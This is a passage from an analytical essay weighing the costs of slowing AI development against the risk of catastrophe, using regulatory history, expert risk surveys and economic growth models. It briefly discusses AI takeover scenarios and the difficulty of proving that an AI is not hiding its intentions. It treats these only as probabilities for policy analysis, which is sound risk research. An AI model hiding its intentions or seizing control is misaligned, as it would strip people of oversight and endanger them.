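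Scientists lost grants, and the public may have lost some knowledge about vaccines and dangerous strains. Nobody can tell whether the pause prevented anything. Suppose each halted project had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. Stopping ten projects for three years would then save 30,000 lives on average, which would far outweigh the loss of a few grants. But there is a 99.7 percent chance that none of the projects would have started a pandemic anyway, in which case the pause would have saved no lives.

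### Why the costs are easier to find

Economists can estimate what an unavailable product would have done by studying people who had it, such as British patients or American farmers. They can't observe a disaster that a restriction prevented, so studies of restrictions tend to include a solid estimate of the cost but only a guess at the benefit, or no figure for it at all.

Better data would not settle whether a restriction was worth its cost. If a technology has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a restriction halves it, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over ten years is about 90 percent without the restriction and 95 percent with it. Even someone who could watch both versions of history would most likely see no catastrophe in either and conclude that the restriction had wasted money.

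The exceptions are restrictions on harms that have already begun, because scientists can measure whether the restriction reduces the harm. Countries around the world agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer has since begun a measurable recovery. The AI equivalent would be a limit aimed at something that already happens, such as agents attacking computers without being told to, because people could count the attacks before and after the limit.

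Politicians face the opposite bias. A regulator who approves a deadly drug has to answer to the victims' families, but one who delays a good drug rarely does, even though the delay may cause just as many deaths, because the families rarely know the drug existed. Peltzman's work was valuable because it made those losses visible. Governments may restrict too much even if studies of their restrictions overstate the net cost.

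### Is this time different?

In *This time is always different*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that anyone who wants to block AI needs concrete reasons to think it unusually dangerous. It is not enough, he says, to claim that AI is smarter, faster or stranger than earlier technologies. Each of the many huge changes of the last few centuries was unprecedented in some way, and opponents could always describe how it might lead to enormous losses. Hanson accepts that each change probably did carry such a risk, but he argues that regions that blocked changes did badly on average.

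This is a reasonable starting point, and the nuclear and drug studies partly support it. But Hanson doesn't list the changes he is averaging over. When a reader asked for an example, he named nuclear energy. The record would look different if it included asbestos or leaded petrol, which countries should have adopted more slowly. Similarly, Malo Bourgon of MIRI testified to Canadian legislators that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, but those who warned about nuclear weapons were right (openparliament.ca).

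Another reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that the sample is biased. When opponents of a change are right, they usually stop it. The changes we can evaluate are mostly the ones that went ahead, and these will look better than the ones people stopped. It is hard to say how much this matters, since opponents also win when they are wrong.

The average is a poor guide if a single loss can outweigh all the gains, as the loss from Vioxx may have. A long run of successes is good evidence that the next technology will probably be fine. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction, and the break-even calculation depends on whether that chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

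A third objection on the same page is that Hanson's evidence comes from regional bans, whose costs can be estimated by comparison with regions that carry on. A global pause would allow no such comparison. It would also cost more than the regional record suggests, because a country that bans a technology alone can still import its products, as Europe could with American soya, or adopt the technology later, once others have paid to develop it. Under a global pause, no country would be allowed to train a model that others could buy.

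The regional record may understate the benefits of a global pause too. Americans escaped thalidomide because it harmed only the people who took it. A country that gave up dangerous AI would get much less protection if a system built elsewhere could spread everywhere. But if every country paused, none would discover the danger for the others, and people would have to learn about it from existing models and small experiments. Hanson thinks they would learn little that way because most knowledge about AI comes from using it.

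The regional cases are a closer match for a slowdown in the United States alone, because Americans could see from Chinese companies roughly what benefits they were missing and perhaps what harms they were avoiding.

### When a temporary restriction stays

Hanson also claims that no committee with the power to hold back a big change until it seemed good has ever then allowed it. He writes that committees have typically just blocked change indefinitely. This is too strong, because the FDA regularly holds back drugs and then approves them, and biologists did much the same for the whole field of recombinant DNA research in 1975. Japan closed all its reactors after Fukushima and has since restarted more than a dozen.

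Matthew Barnett makes a more careful version of the argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments might ban it openly, extend a temporary pause, or set requirements that nobody could meet. He expects a pause to be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so ending it could produce a sudden jump in capabilities, which would give governments another reason to wait. Workers who feared for their jobs might want the pause to continue regardless of safety.

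Barnett's historical examples are less clear than they seem. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and weakened it months before Fukushima, so the three-month closure after the accident returned the country to an existing plan. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which Barnett also cites as one that became permanent, collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests.

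These cases suggest that restrictions last longer when the technology has close substitutes, and end sooner when influential people want to resume using it. Nuclear power and modified crops had close substitutes, so most voters hardly noticed what they had given up, and fossil-fuel companies profited from the lack of competition from nuclear power. Recombinant DNA had no substitute, and the scientists who called the halt wanted to get back to work. If AI development were paused, very rich companies and more than a billion users would press for the pause to end, but existing models would remain available as a substitute, and many workers might prefer them to more advanced ones.

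Barnett gives another reason to doubt that a pause would last, although he uses it to argue against one. The price of computation has halved every two or three years, so training dangerous AI would eventually become cheap. He thinks that preventing it for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Without one, a permanent pause would gradually fail.

Even a small chance that a delay becomes permanent greatly raises its expected cost. In the earlier example, a one-year delay cost $320 billion and a permanent loss cost about 33 times as much, so a 3 percent chance of permanence roughly doubles the expected cost. A 10 percent chance raises it to about $1.4 trillion, and the reduction in catastrophe risk needed to break even rises from 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 2,500. A permanent restriction would presumably also prevent more catastrophes than a one-year delay, which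 would offset some of this cost for anyone who thinks the danger is high.

The wording of the law can change these odds. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would end automatically, much as the FDA's time to object did before 1962. His capability thresholds are closer to the later drug law, because they would block a model until its safety matched its capabilities. Barnett's worry applies mainly to the thresholds, since developers might never be able to meet them. A waiting period avoids that problem, but it ends even if nobody has made the model safer.

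## Expert judgments about the chance of catastrophe and what delay would buy

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so every probability in the debate is somebody's judgment. Researchers have asked thousands of people how likely a catastrophe is, but hardly ever how much a delay would reduce that likelihood, which we have to know to apply the break-even test.

### What AI researchers answer

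In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

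Other respondents got slightly different questions, and their answers were inconsistent. One version asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. This covers fewer possibilities, so the answers should have been lower, but the median was 10 percent. Mentioning a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Wording affected the predicted dates even more. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect all occupations to be fully automatable until 2116.

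About 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, which would make the results too high. Under the extreme assumption that everyone who did not reply would have answered zero, the mean would fall from 16.2 to about 2.4 percent, which is still far from negligible.

Self-selection can affect results much more in smaller groups. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of 50 percent to a similar question. At a February 2026 summit for people who work on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

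Some critics think that asking people for a probability of extinction suggests the idea to them. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that let researchers name their own concerns, and only 3 percent mentioned anything apocalyptic. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction might well mention disinformation or job losses first, since those seem much more likely.

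*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Their answers are weak evidence because the models learned from text that includes the human surveys and years of argument about them.

### A tournament and a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 people, about half of them experts and half "superforecasters", who had excellent records at predicting events over a year or two. The participants spent months making forecasts, reading one another's reasoning and trying to persuade one another.

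The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. Extensive debate had barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Excluding a few people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

The Institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. The panel defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

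| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. A takeover that left almost everyone alive would not count as a catastrophe here, although it would in the AI Impacts survey.

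The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert estimated a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70 percent, and the public 35 percent.

LEAP asked its panel what share of its members would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality, and the average prediction was 23 percent. An early report wrongly said that experts gave a 23 percent chance to rapid progress by 2030. The Institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

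### How good are these forecasters?

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, unlike its forecasts of extinction by 2100. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

AI researchers, too, have probably underestimated the pace of AI progress. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047.

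LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, so anyone who shares that view and has underestimated the speed of AI progress has probably underestimated the danger too. But predicting how well AI will do at mathematics is very different from predicting whether it will turn against people. In the tournament, the forecasters most worried about extinction were no more accurate on the short-term questions than those least worried. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with frequent feedback, which questions about extinction don't provide.

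### From one in ten million to one in two

One commentator who opposes a global pause puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of doom below 0.01 percent, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9 percent. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation.

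Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That November he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as a person trying to stop the US military (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*).

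A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the risk over three years near 50 percent if the labs took no proactive steps. A 50 percent risk over three years is about 21 percent a year, so the two statements are consistent.

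Christiano's estimate is about five million times the commentator's, but they are estimates of different things. Christiano thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people, though not necessarily everyone. In 2023 he published estimates of 22 percent for an AI takeover, 20 percent for most people dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46 percent for humanity irreversibly damaging its future in that time. Lists of experts' opinions usually use the 46 percent figure.

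Most of the disagreement is real, however. Economists call a disaster a tail risk when it is unlikely and far worse than the typical outcome, but many people in these surveys do not accept that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Christiano told his Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). When a researcher left Anthropic this year warning of human extinction, prominent AI pioneers backed the warning, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. People who think this way see slowing down as a response to the most likely way for things to go wrong.

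If you don't know whom to believe, you can average the estimates, weighting each by the chance that it is right. Giving the commentator 90 percent of the weight and Christiano's three-year figure the other 10 percent produces an average of 5 percent, almost all of it from Christiano's figure. To get the average below 0.1 percent, you would have to be 99.8 percent sure that he was wrong. But anyone can raise the average by naming a large enough number, so the weights have to depend on how good people's reasons are.

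### What a year would buy

LEAP comes closest to estimating what delay would achieve. The median expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 8 percentage points lower if progress to 2030 is slow than if it is rapid. If slow progress only postponed the danger by a few years, most of that gap should have closed by 2100. The experts apparently think either that society would use the extra time well or that slow progress now means AI will never become powerful enough to be as dangerous. Only the first would be a reason for governments to slow AI down. And a one-year delay would not turn the rapid scenario into the slow one.

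Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives more direct estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which describes five levels of effort. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent at the highest level, where governments cooperate and developers get ten years for safety work. With almost no effort, he puts it at 75 percent, the same figure the AI Futures Project uses for full speed. The plans in between allow one to three years of extra time, or only the few months by which a leading company is ahead.

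Dividing the 68-point difference by ten gives almost 7 points per year, but this is a poor estimate of the effect of one more year, because the plans also differ in how hard people work on safety and how well governments cooperate. A company that went from no safety effort to a serious one might reduce the risk a lot without any delay. The first year of extra time would also probably help more than the tenth.

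Amodei claims that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't say by how much. If the extra time would halve the risk, and the risk is still the 10 to 25 percent he once estimated, the reduction would be 5 to 12.5 percentage points.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. His colleague Thomas Larsen wants to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the first year, since cutting the risk from 40 to 20 percent would be a huge improvement but would still leave it far too high.

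### When delay does little, or adds risk

If developers pause for twelve months and then carry on exactly as before, they face the same danger a year later. People would still gain an extra year before the danger arrived, which is worth an average of 0.1 years of life per person if there is a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. That happens to be the same amount of life the average American would lose from a one-year delay if AI would otherwise have doubled the pace of medical progress. For a pause to gain more than that, someone has to use the time to reduce the risk.

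How much researchers could do with a delay depends partly on which models they have. Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and many researchers hope AI systems will find a solution. If they can, a month of delay once systems that capable exist could be worth much more than a month now.

Christiano nevertheless wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms immediately, because thieves could steal the results. He says extremely unsophisticated intruders recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fixing security might take six to twelve months, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Until then, if a company slowed down at the most dangerous moment, a rival that had stolen its model might race ahead. Christiano thinks the main benefit of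 a delay now is that it would make a later one possible. He admits that few people share his view.

Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that advanced AI might remove, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is large enough compared with these others. With rapid AI progress, the median expert in LEAP sees a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 percent chance of one caused by AI. That leaves roughly 5 percentage points for all other causes, or about 0.07 points a year. Even if superintelligence would end all the other risks the day it arrived, a one-year delay would need to lower the AI risk by only about 0.07 points to offset the extra year of exposure to them.

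War is harder to include, and so is the sudden jump in capabilities that could follow a pause. That jump, which McAleese calls a hardware overhang, would leave people less time to notice problems.

### Writing disasters down and pricing them

The surveys ask for one number that covers every possible catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the estimate up from separate scenarios, an idea taken from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can look up which buildings it covers there.

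For AI, one team would write a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its yearly probability and its cost. An agency would then combine these estimates with data on real incidents, publish the result and commission another scenario. Suppose the scenario is that AI agents shut down a regional power grid, and the underwriters expect this once in 200 years at a cost of $100 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst with a one in five chance of thinking of this scenario unprompted would, on average, count only $100 million of that loss.

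Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to keep a story from seeming more probable because it is frightening. The underwriters can still judge a vividly described catastrophe almost impossible, so the method could lower estimates of risk as well as raise them. A good scenario also identifies the step at which someone could have prevented the disaster, which a survey answer of 5 percent does not.

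Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model but have no results from a real exercise. The model treats disasters as independent, although one might easily trigger another, and they point out that a misaligned AI could read the published scenarios and do something else. Underwriters would also get no feedback on disasters that never happen, so their estimates might be no better than LEAP's. Insurers know how to price damage to buildings but have no experience pricing a disaster that leaves no survivors.

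The method was not designed to measure the effect of delay, but it could be adapted by having underwriters price each scenario twice, once on the current schedule and once with an extra year to prepare. Some answers would be fairly concrete, since engineers know roughly how long it takes to secure a power grid. The answers for a takeover by superintelligent AI would be guesses, as everyone else's are.

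### When both numbers move

The benefit of a delay depends on the risk of catastrophe without it and the fraction of that risk it removes. The table below applies these two factors to the one-year delay from the growth calculations. That delay cost $21 trillion, assuming that AI would have raised growth from 2 to 4 percent and that output never catches up. The table again values the deaths of all Americans at $3,400 trillion.

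| Risk without the delay | Value of cutting it by a tenth | Value of cutting it by half | Cut needed to justify $21 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $34 million | $170 million | Impossible |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | $1.3 trillion | $6.5 trillion | Impossible |
| 5% (AI researchers' median) | $17 trillion | $85 trillion | 12% |
| 16.2% (AI researchers' mean) | $55 trillion | $275 trillion | 4% |
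| 50% (Christiano, three years) | $170 trillion | $850 trillion | 1.2% |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of the risk should reject this delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. For someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, the decision depends on how much a year's delay would reduce it, which almost nobody has estimated. Someone who agrees with Christiano should favor the delay if they think it would reduce the risk even slightly.

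A cheaper restriction could be worth its cost under the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, but not under the commentator's. If the delay cost $320 billion, it would need to remove only 2.5 percent of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent risk to justify that cost. If the risk were one in ten million, as the commentator estimates, the delay would still cost about a thousand times as much as eliminating the risk would be worth.

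Side effects matter most in the middle of the table. Suppose a year's delay cuts a 5 percent risk by a fifth, to 4 percent. That reduction is worth $34 trillion, well above the cost of the delay. If the delay also adds half a percentage point to the chance of an equally bad outcome, such as a war over AI, the benefit falls to $17 trillion, which is less than the cost.

The table also assumes that every catastrophe kills everyone, but the AI researchers' 5 percent estimate includes disempowerment that people might survive. If people survived half of these catastrophes, and surviving one were half as bad as dying in it, the cut needed in that row would rise from 12 to about 16 percent.

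## Economic models of growth against catastrophe

The break-even sum values a restriction at a single moment. But if AI makes people richer every year, and every year also carries some danger, a society has to decide how long to keep going. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) has the simplest model of that choice. Jones expects "weak links" to hold back AI's effect on growth, but here he assumes that AI works spectacularly well.

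### When to stop

In the model, running advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and brings a yearly risk d that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. After that the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. If u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year with consumption c, and death counts as zero, society should choose T to make this as large as possible:

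e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving, and the second is how well the survivors live.

Running AI for one more year makes people richer by a fraction g in every later year, but it also brings a chance d of losing all those years. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as g is greater than d × v, so society should stop when

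v = g/d

Jones starts v, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, at 6. Valuing the life of a 40-year-old with about 40 years left at $10 million gives $250,000 a year, about six times average American consumption, which he puts at around $40,000 a year.

Suppose g is 10 percent and d is 1 percent. The first year of AI then brings a gain of 0.10 years of consumption against an expected loss of 0.06, so society should go ahead. People value their lives more as they get richer, so v rises, and society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. If d is 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.12 from the start and society should never switch the AI on.

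On the highest estimates of the danger, the risk clearly outweighs the benefits of growth. Christiano's estimate implies a risk of about 21 percent a year, and with v at 6, growth would have to be more than 120 percent a year to make up for that.

### What extra money is worth to the rich

How quickly v rises depends on risk aversion, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), an extra dollar loses half its value each time consumption doubles. When it is 2, the dollar loses three quarters of its value. The table shows how this affects wellbeing if today's level is 6.

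| Consumption | Wellbeing, risk aversion 1 | Wellbeing, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 55 times today's | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.0 |

With logarithmic utility, v equals wellbeing, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10 percent growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With risk aversion of 2, v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4.4 percent. Both results match Jones's, apart from rounding.

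The 40-year gamble gives a two-thirds chance of a wellbeing of 10, so its average is 6.7, slightly better than a certain 6. With risk aversion of 2, the same gamble averages 4.7, because even unlimited wealth could only raise wellbeing from 6 to 7.

Jones thinks risk aversion above 1 is more plausible, partly because people with risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility) or below would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty if AI offered unlimited consumption immediately.

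But some evidence points to lower risk aversion. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, by Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers both of Jones's papers and cites studies in which a 10 percent rise in income goes with a 5 to 10 percent rise in the value of a statistical life. This implies risk aversion of only about 0.3 to 0.8. In Jones's model, v would then never reach 10, so society would run the AI forever, even though that makes extinction certain in the end. Hardly anyone would accept this. The most likely explanation is that studies of people with fairly ordinary differences in income are a poor guide to a 55-fold rise.

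### Longer lives

Jones's second model adds the possibility that AI might help people live longer. In this model, society chooses once between adopting AI and never adopting it, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes unlimited, and the death rate may fall by half, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

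| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2, longer lives raise the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. They would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if AI did not increase growth. Longer lives matter this much because an extra dollar is worth little to someone who is already rich, while an extra year of life is worth at least as much to them as to anyone else.

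The 29 percent is the risk worth taking when the alternative is never to have AI, so using it as an argument against slowing down is a mistake. If society could adopt the same AI a year later, the delay would be only as bad as a 0.6 percent risk of extinction, on the same assumptions. That is close to the 1 in 160 calculated from the growth forecasts by a different method. The model's assumption that AI halves the death rate on the day of adoption also favors AI.

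Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption, removing almost all discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction would destroy more. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. This figure assumes that the birth rate stays the same while the death rate halves, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example, Jones fixes the number of births each year, so doubling the length of life only doubles the population, and the acceptable risk is 50 percent.

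### The Covid-19 benchmark

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans responded by cutting back on work, shopping and travel, which cost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be reasonable.

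Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. Lashkari adds that Covid killed identifiable people and that the cost of avoiding it was fairly clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less obvious what to spend money on. People could also lower their own risk of Covid by staying at home, which would not protect them from an AI takeover, so their behaviour in 2020 is little evidence of what they would pay towards a shared defence.

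If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). That is a single payment to protect decades of life, and spread over 10 to 20 years it comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year, if it removes the whole risk.

Jones then builds a model in which spending removes only part of the risk. In his main case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. He sets risk aversion at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If society also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, it should spend 29.5 percent.

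Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times, varying the risk from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year makes sense in most cases, even for people who care only about themselves.

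### Ten years counted as one

These results are much too high for the assumptions behind them. In the main case, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The policy costs 15.8 percent of GDP, or about $13,400 per person each year, which adds up to $134,000 over the ten years, four times the value of the lower risk.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but he measures spending in ten-year blocks and treats a block as if it cost one year's income. Once this is corrected, the same spending makes sense only if the risk is ten times as high.

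| Best yearly spending | Risk in Jones's model | Risk needed when all ten years count |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% of GDP | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% of GDP | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% of GDP | 2% | 20% |

With the correction, the first dollar spent against a 1 percent risk returns only about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. It would also be zero in most of the simulated runs, none of which has a risk above 2 percent. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year becomes worthwhile when the risk reaches about 2.6 percent.

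Jones chose a 1 percent risk to be cautious, but his conclusion doesn't hold at that level. It does hold at 5 percent, the AI researchers' median answer, which would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, or about $2.7 trillion.

All of this depends on the guess that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk, and there is no evidence for that guess. For comparison, Lashkari notes that the United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change, a danger with more predictable trends and more concrete disasters than AI.

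### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue for more prevention, but with far smaller sums. They write for longtermists, people especially concerned with humanity's distant future. They argue that governments don't need to share this concern, because the cost-benefit analysis US agencies already use supports much more prevention than now takes place.

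In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of vaccines, monitoring for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the package easily passes a cost-benefit test. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

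The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture, but the estimate is still a judgment.

For AI, though, the answer would hold even if the judgment were badly wrong. Most of the money goes to biology. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade, about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in three months. By the same method, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in ten million would still reject the spending, but almost everyone who answered the surveys should support it.

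That makes a small safety budget much easier to defend than one measured in percentages of GDP, like Jones's. One percent of American GDP is $320 billion a year, hundreds of times what Shulman and Thornley would spend on AI safety.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches the most cautious conclusions of all. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The paper imagines a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity. In the model, growth rises to 30 percent a year if AI takes over economic decisions, but remains at 1.75 percent if people stay in charge, because they are too slow to sustain the higher rate.

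With risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts the takeover only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. With logarithmic utility the limit rises to 45 percent, and with risk aversion of 2 it falls to about 1 in 87,000.

Growiec and Prettner's planner would also accept certain extinction, as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after that point counts for only about 0.28 percent of the total. The model may be very cautious about the present, but it gives almost no weight to people in the 23rd century.

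The 0.28 percent depends heavily on how far above subsistence people are assumed to live today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and their results fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if an American could survive on about a dollar a year. With risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth around 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6 years. If we put 6 into Growiec and Prettner's model and change nothing else, the planner accepts a risk of about 16 percent.

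Their other main result is more robust. With logarithmic utility, the planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of the world's annual consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to 80 percent. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because, with consumption growing by 30 percent a year, people who gave up seven eighths of it would return to today's standard of living in about seven years. But the calculation assumes that the spending removes the risk completely and that growth stays at 30 percent while most output goes to safety.

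### Stretching the value of a life

Jones's models and Shulman and Thornley's calculations all depend on the value of a statistical life. US agencies infer this value mainly from the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs, and the changes in risk economists study are often around 1 in 10,000 a year. The risk of extinction differs in size from these job risks, and extinction would also kill everyone else.

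Multiplying the risk by 6 works only while the risk is small, because people can't pay more than they have. The table uses the wellbeing figures for risk aversion of 2 to show where this starts to fail. It compares the share of consumption that a person should permanently give up to remove a risk of immediate death with 6 times the risk.

| Risk removed | By multiplication | From wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
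| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 600% | 86% |

The usual method is therefore good enough for a restriction that lowers the risk by a percentage point, but it overstates the value of removing a very large risk. The earlier figure of $850 trillion for halving the 50 percent risk that Christiano estimates is much too high, although the true value would still far exceed the cost of a year's delay.

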